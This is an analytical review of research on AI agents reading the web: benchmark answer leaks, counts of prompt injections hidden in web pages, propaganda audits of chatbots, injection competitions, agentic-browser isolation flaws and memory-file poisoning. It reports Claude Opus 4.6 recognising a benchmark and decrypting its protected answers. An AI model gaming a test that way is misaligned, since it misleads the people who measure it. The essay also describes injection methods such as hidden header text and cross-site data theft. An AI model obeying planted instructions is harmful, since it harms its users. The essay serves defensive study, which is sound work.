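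Han and colleagues detected leaks only by web address and on one site, so they probably missed some. When they limited the agents to pages published before each test came out, scores fell on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, which suggests that other sites were also leaking answers. But agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages at the time, perhaps because their tools couldn't read those pages.

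In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the contents of the pages instead. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, on six medical tests and had a language model judge whether each page gave away the answer. The agent found leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set from Indian medical entrance exams that many revision sites have copied. For MedXpertQA, a recent test, the figure was about 1%. On MedMCQA, the agent's working answer was correct 19% of the time just before it found a leaked answer and 79% of the time one step later.

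The study estimates that this inflated scores by up to 4% on 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That estimate looks too high, because the agent found the answers to only three of those questions, which could add at most 2 percentage points, and finding a question without its answer gave no consistent benefit.

A model can also see many of the answers online without its score changing much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without.

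More capable agents may deliberately search for a test's answers. In BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic flagged 11 questions that Claude Opus 4.6 had answered in an unintended way. When the company blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got eight right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, the model had worked out which test it was taking and recovered the protected answers from public sites. Leak rates for agents that find a page by chance may therefore underestimate the rate for an agent that deliberately searches for withheld material.

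Practical knowledge that a safety filter removes is probably harder to recover this way than an exam answer, which fits on a single page.

Restricting an agent's sources helps only if those sources don't contain the withheld text. Valyu, a commercial agent that appears to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers on the 100 MedQA questions, but its leak rate was 78% on a test whose questions came from PubMed articles.

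## Web surveys: how much online text is aimed at AI systems

People wrote the Wikipedia articles and warning pages in the refusal experiments for human readers, but some authors write for AI systems. Some put instructions into a page for any agent that reads it to follow, and some publish persuasive articles mainly so that chatbots will find and repeat them. Researchers count the instructions by searching copies of the web. They have mostly studied the persuasive articles indirectly, by asking chatbots questions and checking the answers.

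### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari and colleagues published the most detailed count of instructions. They searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, which gave them 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Their software looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. After checking the matches, partly by hand, the team confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, which belonged to only 285 hosts:

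9,676 / 1,200,000,000 ≈ 0.000008

That is about eight pages per million. The team calls this a lower bound because searching for known phrases misses unusual wording, disguised text and most other languages.

The team found another 3,312 instructions with Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387. The new instructions came from 1,757 additional hosts. About 1,000 hosts in the combined collection used one identical template, so the number of independent authors is probably far smaller than the number of hosts. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the instructions, so a filter for those templates would catch nearly the whole collection, at least until the authors changed the wording.

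Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already had an instruction aimed at AI systems in that copy.

### Site owners, job applicants and a few thieves

Site operators placed 80.6% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Outside contributors, such as people posting job adverts, placed 17.6%, and commenters placed 1.8% (220 cases). The earlier example of a hotel review with a hidden command belongs to this last and smallest group. Operators can place more instructions because they can change one server setting to send the same instruction with every page on the site.

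The table gives the purposes that the team inferred from all 15,387 instructions. Some have more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
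| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal information | 13 | 10 |

Most of these instructions seem to come from website owners who don't want companies to collect their text and are trying to spoil the copies. On job sites, some employers use instructions to detect applications written by AI, while 48 instructions promote a candidate to an employer's screening software. Only 13 instructions are meant to steal information, and 157 contain computer commands, some of which would delete data.

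About 87% of the instructions are invisible to a person reading the page. Many are in HTTP headers, lines that a server sends before the page and browsers don't display. Others are in code comments or in text the same colour as the background.

### What 13 models did with the instructions

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether models follow these instructions. They picked 100 different instructions, each with the page it came from, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Every model received every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials, and the researchers read each answer.

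| Format of the page | Model obeyed the instruction | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| HTML, the page's source code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text obeyed most often, 8% of the time. Larger and commercial models obeyed 2.4% to 3.4% of the time in that format.

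Converting a page to plain text removes the evidence that someone hid a sentence. White text on a white background, for example, becomes an ordinary sentence in the article. The HTML still contains the colour setting, or the comment tags around a hidden sentence, which can give the model some reason to treat the sentence as foreign to the page.

The failures complicate this explanation. HTML and full responses are long, and many of them exceeded the amount of text a model could take in. A model that produces nothing usable hasn't resisted the instruction. But leaving out the failed trials only raises the rate for HTML from 1.1% to about 1.4%, which is still well below 3.9%. Snapshots seldom caused failures and had the same low rate, so they seem to be better evidence that structure helps. (A snapshot may also omit text that the page never displays, in which case the model had no instruction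 to obey.)

Commercial models pointed out the instruction in 25.1% of trials, compared with 4.8% for small models. In six trials, a model recognised the instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to German.

These rates are for text that happens to be on the web, most of it crude and none of it adapted to a particular model. They are weak evidence about determined attackers, who succeed much more often in purpose-built tests. The models also only had to write a summary, and had no tools through which an instruction could do damage.

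### Google's scan and the security companies' sightings

Google ran a similar search on several of Common Crawl's monthly snapshots, each with two to three billion pages. It searched for common phrases, had its Gemini model judge whether the text was out of place on the page, and had people review the remaining matches. As in the other survey, most of the first matches came from harmless material about prompt injection.

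The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Snapshots also differ in size, and a larger one would contain more cases even if the practice had not spread. Two points in time are weak evidence of a trend, although Google expects both the number and the sophistication of attacks to grow.

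Google's survey found pranksters trying to change an assistant's tone of voice and businesses asking assistants to recommend them over competitors. One site tries to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Some authors try to help by asking for useful context in any summary of their page. Google also found a small number of attempts at theft and several attempts to delete the files on a user's machine, though it considered the deletion attempts unlikely to work. It did not find significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

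Security companies have reported more worrying individual cases. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling, but it did not find a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Khodayari and colleagues mention a report from Palo Alto Networks, the parent company of the research group Unit 42, on instructions that are disguised or appear only when the page's code runs. Both companies sell defences against such attacks and benefit from publicity about them. Their reports are good evidence that these techniques exist outside the laboratory, but not of how common they are.

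### The Pravda network

A search for instructions can't find text that only makes a claim, like the inflated hotel rating in the earlier example. The best-known source of such text is a group of pro-Russian websites called Pravda. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* counts 150 domains. The sites mostly republish and translate material from other pro-Kremlin sources. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) report that they published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, and argue that the network's real audience is AI systems. Their report, *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, was written for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites.

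NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread. According to InfoRadar (2025), a publication of Romania's defence ministry, the auditors asked each chatbot about each story in three styles, which gave 450 answers. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 33% of answers, debunked it in 48% and gave no clear answer in 18%. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles directly.

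A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the finding and got a far lower rate. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, asking each question four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

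The choice of questions doesn't fully explain the gap between 33% and 5%. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's own report, and they produced 160 of the answers. Even if all 21 supporting answers had come from those five questions, the rate would be:

21 / 160 ≈ 13%

The rest of the gap must come from other differences between the audits, such as the choice of chatbots, the date, the selection of those five questions or the marking. Alyukov and colleagues partly blame the marking. They say NewsGuard did not publish all its questions or its marking scheme, and counted some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged the claim as disinformation.

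### Grooming or gaps in the news

The two groups also disagree about why chatbots cite these sites. NewsGuard calls the cause "grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web so that AI systems absorb the network's claims. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. When a chatbot searches for such a subject, it finds whatever other pages cover it.

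The researchers tested whether grooming had worked by comparing types of question. If it had, Pravda links should have appeared for all kinds of claim. But of the 34 citations, 14 appeared in answers to NewsGuard's very specific questions and 20 in answers to the researchers' own questions about obscure details in Pravda stories. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced none. Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, so the pattern may partly reflect how that chatbot's search tool works.

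This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that the network has changed chatbots' answers in general. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing an event. Lawfare gives the example of a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen, whom Russian state media reported killed in a missile strike in January 2025. Hansen never existed, so at first there were no reliable articles about him. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes everything, including stories that Western media cover well.

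Evidence that people intend to influence AI systems is easier to find than evidence that they succeed. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* relays a Bloomberg report on leaked plans from a Kremlin-linked unit for 200,000 German web pages designed to influence AI systems. Alyukov and colleagues point out that propagandists have budgets to justify, so such plans may be exaggerated.

For someone designing an agent, the two explanations lead to the same weak point. In both, the false claim reaches the model through a search when the user asks the question, so a developer could remove every Pravda article from its training data and still get these answers. (Pravda articles may reach training data too. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 of the network's English pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.)

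### Audits from 2026

Later audits have not established a single rate. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reported on an audit by Demos, a British think tank. Its researchers tested five models in English, French and German, using 50 claims from a fake human rights organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Miller (2026), a co-author of the audit report, writes in the summary *AI Manipulation* that 98% of the organisation's audited pages gave AI crawlers unlimited permission to extract text. OpenAI objected that the audit had used a retired model that was never part of ChatGPT, and Mistral objected that the researchers had tested a raw model and not its finished product.

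The most favourable results came from a test that NewsGuard took part in, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The test put 30 questions about 15 recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots that could search the web. Half the questions were neutral, and half assumed the story was true. NPR also gave the questions to ordinary search engines, counting a failure when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. By that standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots. The short AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either.

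*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, 2026) took the opposite approach and used only questions about subjects that Russian state-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely mention, such as the supposed capture of a Ukrainian village.

| Audit | Questions about | Models | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 stories spread by Pravda | 10 | 450 | 33% repeated the claim |
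| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Mix of well-known and obscure claims | 4 | 416 | 5% supported the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | 50 lurid claims from one organisation | 5 | 3,000 | 16.6% served its purposes; 30.9% did not reveal its status |
| NPR, August 2026 | 15 recent false stories | 6 | 180 | About 75% debunked the claim |
| GDI, October 2026 | Data voids only | 2 | 256 | About 70% repeated the claim |

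The results in the last column don't measure the same thing. GDI counted an answer as repeating a claim even if the chatbot named its source and added a warning. Claude, for instance, attributed the village's capture to Russia's defence ministry and explained that it had found no independent confirmation. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%. As a share of all the answers, that is:

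Claude: 0.70 × 0.28 ≈ 20%

Mistral: 0.71 × 0.48 ≈ 34%

These are still high rates, and they come from 2026 models. They support the view that chatbots do worst where reliable coverage is missing, though GDI had no comparison group of well-covered subjects. Answers also varied between attempts. Across eight attempts at the question about the village, Mistral's answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact. An audit that posed each question only once could easily record either answer.

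GDI also tried blocking 191 known sites. The sites almost disappeared from Claude's search results, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim did not clearly change. With only 34 matched pairs of answers, the test could have missed a moderate effect. It still suggests that a claim can reach a chatbot through sites that aren't on any list of known sites.

The small audits included questions few people ask, such as those about an obscure village. Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, tried to correct for this by having a program generate questions from samples of documented propaganda and ordinary news. Across five models, they found substantially less propaganda than the small audits suggested, and very little in response to questions like those people normally ask about Ukraine. These results are probably the best guide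 to how much propaganda a typical user sees.

Citation counts make the problem look much worse, but a chatbot may cite a source in order to dispute it. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the American think tank FDD, reports that major AI platforms cite propaganda in most of their answers about international conflicts. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 of the 34 answers with a Pravda link did not support the false claim, although about a third of those 30 presented the site as one side of a legitimate disagreement.

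### What a crawl leaves out

Nearly all surveys of web instructions aimed at AI systems depend on Common Crawl, which stores only part of what an agent can read. It skips pages behind a login and sites that disallow crawling, so it omits most social media. Google has seen prompt injections on social media and plans a separate study of them. Common Crawl also omits email and shared documents, which many agents read.

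The crawler also doesn't run the scripts that modern pages use to load their text. For this reason, DFRLab found, Common Crawl had stored many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, without the article text. An agent using a normal browser would see the full text. The crawl would also miss any instruction that a script writes into a page.

Crawls also miss text that a site shows only to AI agents, and Khodayari and colleagues could not measure how often this happens. When they reopened pages in January 2026 to see whether the instructions were visible, 1,583 were gone. In most cases the owner may have changed the page, as with an expired job advert, but some sites may have been hiding text from the researchers' automated browser. The team reloaded pages in a normal browser and checked them by hand to reduce this uncertainty.

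All these gaps tend to make the counts too low, and the undercount may be worst for the most dangerous instructions. Someone targeting one company's agent has good reason to hide from Common Crawl, whereas a site owner who wants to deter every crawler does not.

### Why a count of pages is not a count of harmed users

An instruction on a page harms someone only after several further steps:

harm = agent visits × share where the model receives the text × share where it obeys × share where obeying does damage

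The surveys count pages that contain instructions for AI systems, but an agent's exposure depends on which pages it opens. Khodayari and colleagues found such instructions to be rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, so page counts may overstate how often agents encounter them. Only companies that run agents or websites have records of agents' visits, and they have published little about them.

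The second term could be small for many of the instructions, because 5,408 of the 12,075 in the Common Crawl sample were in HTTP headers, and a browsing tool that passes on only the page's text would drop them. The trials give an estimate of the third term for one task. For the fourth term, an agent that obeys the most common template writes some random numbers, which spoils a summary but does no lasting damage.

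The count can also understate the danger. An instruction counts as one case out of 15,387 even if thousands of agents read the page it is on, or if it targets an agent with access to company email. Khodayari and colleagues worry about customer-service agents because, although few instructions target them, these agents may have access to customer records and payment systems.

The chatbot audits have the same limitation. They measure how often a chatbot gives bad answers to questions researchers chose, but not how many people ask those questions or believe the answers. In NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and included a warning about it in the sixth paragraph. NPR marked this as a failure, but some readers would have read far enough to see the warning.

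## Attack tests and incident reports: agents taking orders from web pages

Early research on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which a stranger plants instructions in text the model will fetch. They named this indirect prompt injection and tried it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools, and on small applications they had built with GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the Edge browser, and it followed instructions there that the user couldn't see.

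Greshake and colleagues described individual demonstrations and didn't measure how often they worked. They also listed harms that might follow once models could use other software, such as theft of private data, fraud, false summaries, and messages that spread from one email assistant to the next. They argued that their attack takes less money and skill than planting a backdoor in a model, and almost no knowledge of the model. Instead of planting hundreds of documents and waiting for the next training run, an attacker can use a single page, which may work as soon as an agent opens it.

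### Orders and access

An agent that mistakes part of a web page for an order carries it out with whatever access its user has given it, so the damage depends on that access as well as on the model. A chatbot that can only write text might recommend the wrong hotel. If the user has connected the same model to email and a bank card, the same mistake could expose their private messages or lose them money. A model that rarely obeys planted text but handles a company's payments may therefore be a bigger risk than one that obeys it more often but only summarises articles.

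Attack tests usually set up a scenario with a task, some tools and a harmful action that the tools make possible. The attack's success rate depends on both the scenario and the model, so it can change even if the model stays the same.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with several model developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models.

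Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email or fixing a bug. The participant controlled one passage of what the agent was reading, and had to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In one scenario, the participant had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss the deadline. In most scenarios, the agent's final message also had to hide what it had done. A program checked the action, and a language model graded the message.

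Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both figures leave out most attacks in which the agent did the damage but gave it away. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its final message also met the graders' criteria in about 53% of those cases:

0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085

Anyone more worried about the action than about its concealment should use the 16%.

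Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants still found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, they found at least one in every scenario.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation so far and knew the exact action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to guess or discover both. But the rates are averages over all attempts, including beginners' failures, and a few skilled participants accounted for a disproportionate share of the successes. An expert with the same information would presumably do better than the average.

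The researchers then tested each of 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack that beats the most robust model will therefore probably work on many others. One template, with only small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

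More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between attack success rates and scores on a difficult science exam was weak and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the exam, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think the way a developer trains its models matters more than their general ability. The competition can't show whether the choice of pretraining documents contributes, since no two models differed only in that.

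Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* notes. The same report calls a newer three-week contest, which targets agents inside the software that companies actually ship, the largest and most realistic test of its kind. (Beam's developer is one of the sponsors.)

### Planted reviews in an online shop

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports far higher success rates for attacks that any shopper or seller could carry out. The researchers planted text only in the reviews, ratings and product details on a working copy of an online shop. Their goals included making the agent buy a certain product, reveal personal information or cancel an order. They tested two browser agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with two models.

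| Agent | Model | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | GPT-5 | 41.7% | 22.9% |
| NanoBrowser | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.6% | 37.0% |
| BrowserUse | GPT-5 | 53.0% | 19.2% |
| BrowserUse | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.8% | 45.3% |

The table covers 1,872 of the study's 3,168 runs. The other 1,296 tested direct attacks, in which the researchers altered the user's own request. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the success rate by 27 points in NanoBrowser but by only one point in BrowserUse, so testing the model alone would not have predicted how either agent behaved.

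In the competition, GPT-5 took the harmful action in at most about 3% of attempts. The two studies' results probably differ for several reasons. Wang and colleagues chose their attacks from a larger pool after trial runs, whereas the competition's average includes every failed attempt. The shop agents also worked through a whole task in a browser, and many of the attackers' goals were close to what the user had asked for.

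Another comparison in the study supports this last explanation. Attacks on BrowserUse succeeded 71% of the time when the attacker's product was the same kind as the one the user wanted, 31% when it was from another category, and 6% when the attacker's goal had nothing to do with buying. NanoBrowser's rate fell similarly between the first two cases, from 79% to 28%, but did not fall further with the unrelated goal. An agent looking for a hotel room may be much easier to steer towards another hotel than towards the user's email.

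Such steering is hard to notice. Attacks aimed at the user succeeded about half the time but disrupted the user's task in only 19% of runs, so a user who checks that the order arrived may find nothing wrong.

Better agents might be more exposed to these attacks. BrowserUse obeyed the planted text in 71% of runs when it started from the shop's home page, and in 97% when the researchers started it at the planted text. In many of the runs where the attack failed, the agent had apparently made a mistake before it reached the planted text. Wang and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound for more capable agents. This assumes that agents get better at shopping without getting better at ignoring planted instructions, and both models they tested are now old.

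The researchers also added false promotional claims to a product photograph. The agent chose the product, a 15-pack of Diet Pepsi, in 10% of trials with the original photograph and 77% with the edited one. Giving the product a low rating reduced this to 23%. Like the inflated hotel rating, this attack gave the agent false information rather than an order.

### The first attempt and the sixty-fourth

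A test that allows one attempt per task measures something different from a test that lets the attacker revise and try again. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) reports results from both kinds of test for seven models on 1,024 tasks. For each task, it first used a fixed piece of planted text, then allowed up to 64 attempts in total, adapting the text to the agent's responses and stopping as soon as one version worked. The table gives results for five of the seven models. Its last two columns separate adapted attacks meant only to change the agent's answer from those meant to change something in an application.

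| Model | Fixed text | Up to 64 attempts | Changed the answer | Changed an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Sonnet 5 is by far the most robust of the five models against adapted attacks, although GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 look equally safe, and safer than Sonnet 5, when the attack text is fixed. A low attack success rate on a first attempt may only show that the text was wrong for that model.

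The columns on the right matter for anyone deciding what access to give an agent. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were much less likely to change something in an application than to give a corrupted answer. For Kimi K2, the two were almost equally likely.

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be:

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on one of Gray Swan's tests, a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. From that rate, this formula predicts 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The attempts are clearly not independent. Attacks succeed early in some scenarios and fail in others however many times the attacker tries. Applying the formula would therefore overstate the risk from repeated attacks,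 though the single-attempt rate alone would greatly understate it.

Real attackers can make many attempts with little effort, because each agent visit to a planted page is another try. They may never learn which visits succeeded, which makes it harder to adapt the text, but anyone can open an account with a commercial agent and practise on it.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

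Later models did much better on the tests their cards describe. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. On a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in the card. It also says Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

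If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true rate as high as 2.8% at the usual 95% level. They aren't a random sample, because somebody had to think of them, and the company decides which tests to publish. The 31% for Sonnet 5 in *BrowseSafe++* suggests that results depend heavily on the test, though Sonnet 5 is a different model and Anthropic's figure applies to its own software, which may add protection.

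In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) also found strong resistance in browsers, where none of 140 multi-step attacks worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The resistance remained when Saban changed the agents' standing instructions, so it must come from the models' training. But in a related test of coding agents, hand-written attacks on the same two models succeeded up to 100% of the time. Saban concludes that developers have trained their models mainly against browser attacks, which get the most attention, and that this training doesn't carry over to coding agents.

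The card for Opus 4.6 shows the reverse pattern, with perfect resistance in coding and much weaker resistance on screen. The two sets of tests use different models and attacks, so they don't directly contradict each other. But they make it hard to name a safe setting, and a good score in one setting is a poor guide to scores in the others.

Recent papers have reported attack success rates of 42% to 98%. Saban attributes these largely to planted text that other software had optimised, and notes that the headline figures tend to come from retired models or the weakest model in each study. That is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes 98% as the normal risk. But Saban's own browser tests may understate the risk, because Saban wrote the attacks by hand. The adapted attacks in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded against a newer GPT model on 65% of tasks.

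Resistance stored in a model's weights shows that training can partly protect it from text it reads later. But this protection comes from training the model to respond to planted instructions in a certain way. None of these tests compares a model trained on a filtered corpus with one trained on an unfiltered corpus.

### The browser rule that keeps sites apart

A browser may have a bank's page and a stranger's page open at the same time. The same-origin policy (an origin is roughly a site's address) prevents the stranger's page from reading or changing the bank's page, and from reading the stored data that keeps the user logged in. The policy applies even when one page displays another inside a frame, as many pages do with advertisements. The browser enforces it in ordinary software, so text on the stranger's page can't override it.

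An agent that works across several sites can get around this rule without breaking it. The user has allowed the agent to read both pages, so an instruction planted on the stranger's page could lead the agent to copy information from the bank's page.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, examined seven browsers with built-in agents at the University of Washington in January and February 2026. They completed an attack on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, in which a test page obtained another site's content. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet gave their agents enough access for the same attack, but the researchers did not demonstrate a complete attack on these three. They conclude that the same-origin policy in these browsers is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

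The attack works only if the other site allows pages to display it in a frame and has fairly relaxed settings for login data. A careful site can refuse both. An advertisement in a frame could also try to obtain content from the page around it. The researchers also found that some agents could read passwords that the browser hides as the user types, and that some had enough access to act on other sites in the user's name.

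Brave's assistant, Edge with Copilot and Firefox's AI Mode offered stronger protection but fewer features. The most restrictive designs give the model only a limited description of the page in a fixed format, while the least restrictive let the agent use the browser much as a person would. For example, a shopping agent confined to one site would be safer, but it couldn't compare prices across sites.

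The researchers gave all seven companies more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end injection, and Anthropic had not replied by April 2026. The researchers' page from that month lists no fixes, though any of these browsers may have changed since. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," Kohlbrenner warned in a statement quoted in Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*.

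### Flaws in released products

The security firm Trail of Bits independently reached a similar conclusion in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 13, 2026), which describes working attacks on agentic browsers. Some took a user's data, and others caused session confusion, a mix-up over which logged-in session an action belongs to. Browser makers had spent years separating sites to prevent such problems, and adding an agent with access to everything brought them back.

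Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because the companies declined to coordinate the disclosure. Users can't tell whether their browser was affected, and outsiders can't check whether the companies have fixed their products. The firm urges developers to extend the same-origin policy to agents, which is one form of content isolation.

A November 2026 test shows that limiting an agent's access doesn't stop a page from influencing it. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) put a planted review page on a live site and asked four released browser agents for a recommendation, 20 times for each attack. With a plain instruction on the page, Edge with Copilot chose the attacker's listing in 20% of trials, while Comet and OpenAI's Codex browser never did. The researchers' own, more elaborate attack succeeded in 100% of trials on Edge, 60% on Comet and 20% on Codex, but did no better than the plain instruction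 on Brave's assistant.

Edge was among the more secure browsers in the Washington study, yet it was the easiest of these three to mislead. The results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked what a misled agent could reach, and *Voluntary Servitude* asked how easily a page could mislead it. An agent with little access that is easy to fool will give bad advice, but it probably won't empty an account. (With only 20 trials, zero successes is also weak evidence of safety, since a true rate of 5% would produce it about 36% of the time.)

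In all these cases, researchers found the flaw and demonstrated it themselves. Their demonstrations prove that an attack is possible in a product people use, which a test in a simulated shop can't do, but they don't show that any thief has used such an attack.

### Text that stays in an agent's memory

A page normally leaves the model's context when the task ends. But some agents keep memory files, notes that the software saves and adds to the context of later sessions. If an agent copies planted text into such a file, the attack continues in those sessions.

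In 2023, Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a ChatGPT add-on could save whole conversations, including any documents the model had fetched and any instructions in them. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that some of the browsers they tested met the conditions for planting text in a chatbot's memory, but the researchers did not complete the attack.

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues at the University of Washington have since tested agents' memory files directly. According to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's summary of their July 2026 preprint, they found that text planted in these files could be used to attack both the current session and later ones. Success varied with the system, the model and the attacker's goal. These were research tests, and the summary doesn't describe an attack on a real user.

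To a user, an agent with planted text in its memory behaves much like a model trained on poisoned data. It read something once, perhaps weeks ago, and has acted differently ever since. Starting a new conversation doesn't fix the problem, because the software loads the same memory file again.

However, a corrupted memory file still affects the agent through what it reads. The model's weights haven't changed, so deleting the file removes the problem at once. By contrast, the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining survived three rounds of clean training. A corrupted memory file also affects only one user, or one organisation if its agents share the file.

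Memory files may be less carefully guarded than training data, because the agent fills them during use with whatever it decides to save. Once a sentence from a web page is in the file, it may look no different from a preference the user typed in. An agent that keeps notes on the papers it reads could also gradually collect the material its developer had filtered out of the training data, and start every session with it.

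### Everyday risk

The competition's lowest rate, 0.5%, applies when somebody is attacking that agent, in that scenario, with a good view of what it is doing. Most pages contain no attack at all. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed instructions to AI systems on about eight pages in a million, and the models they tested obeyed at most 3.9% of the time on average:

0.000008 × 0.039 ≈ 0.0000003

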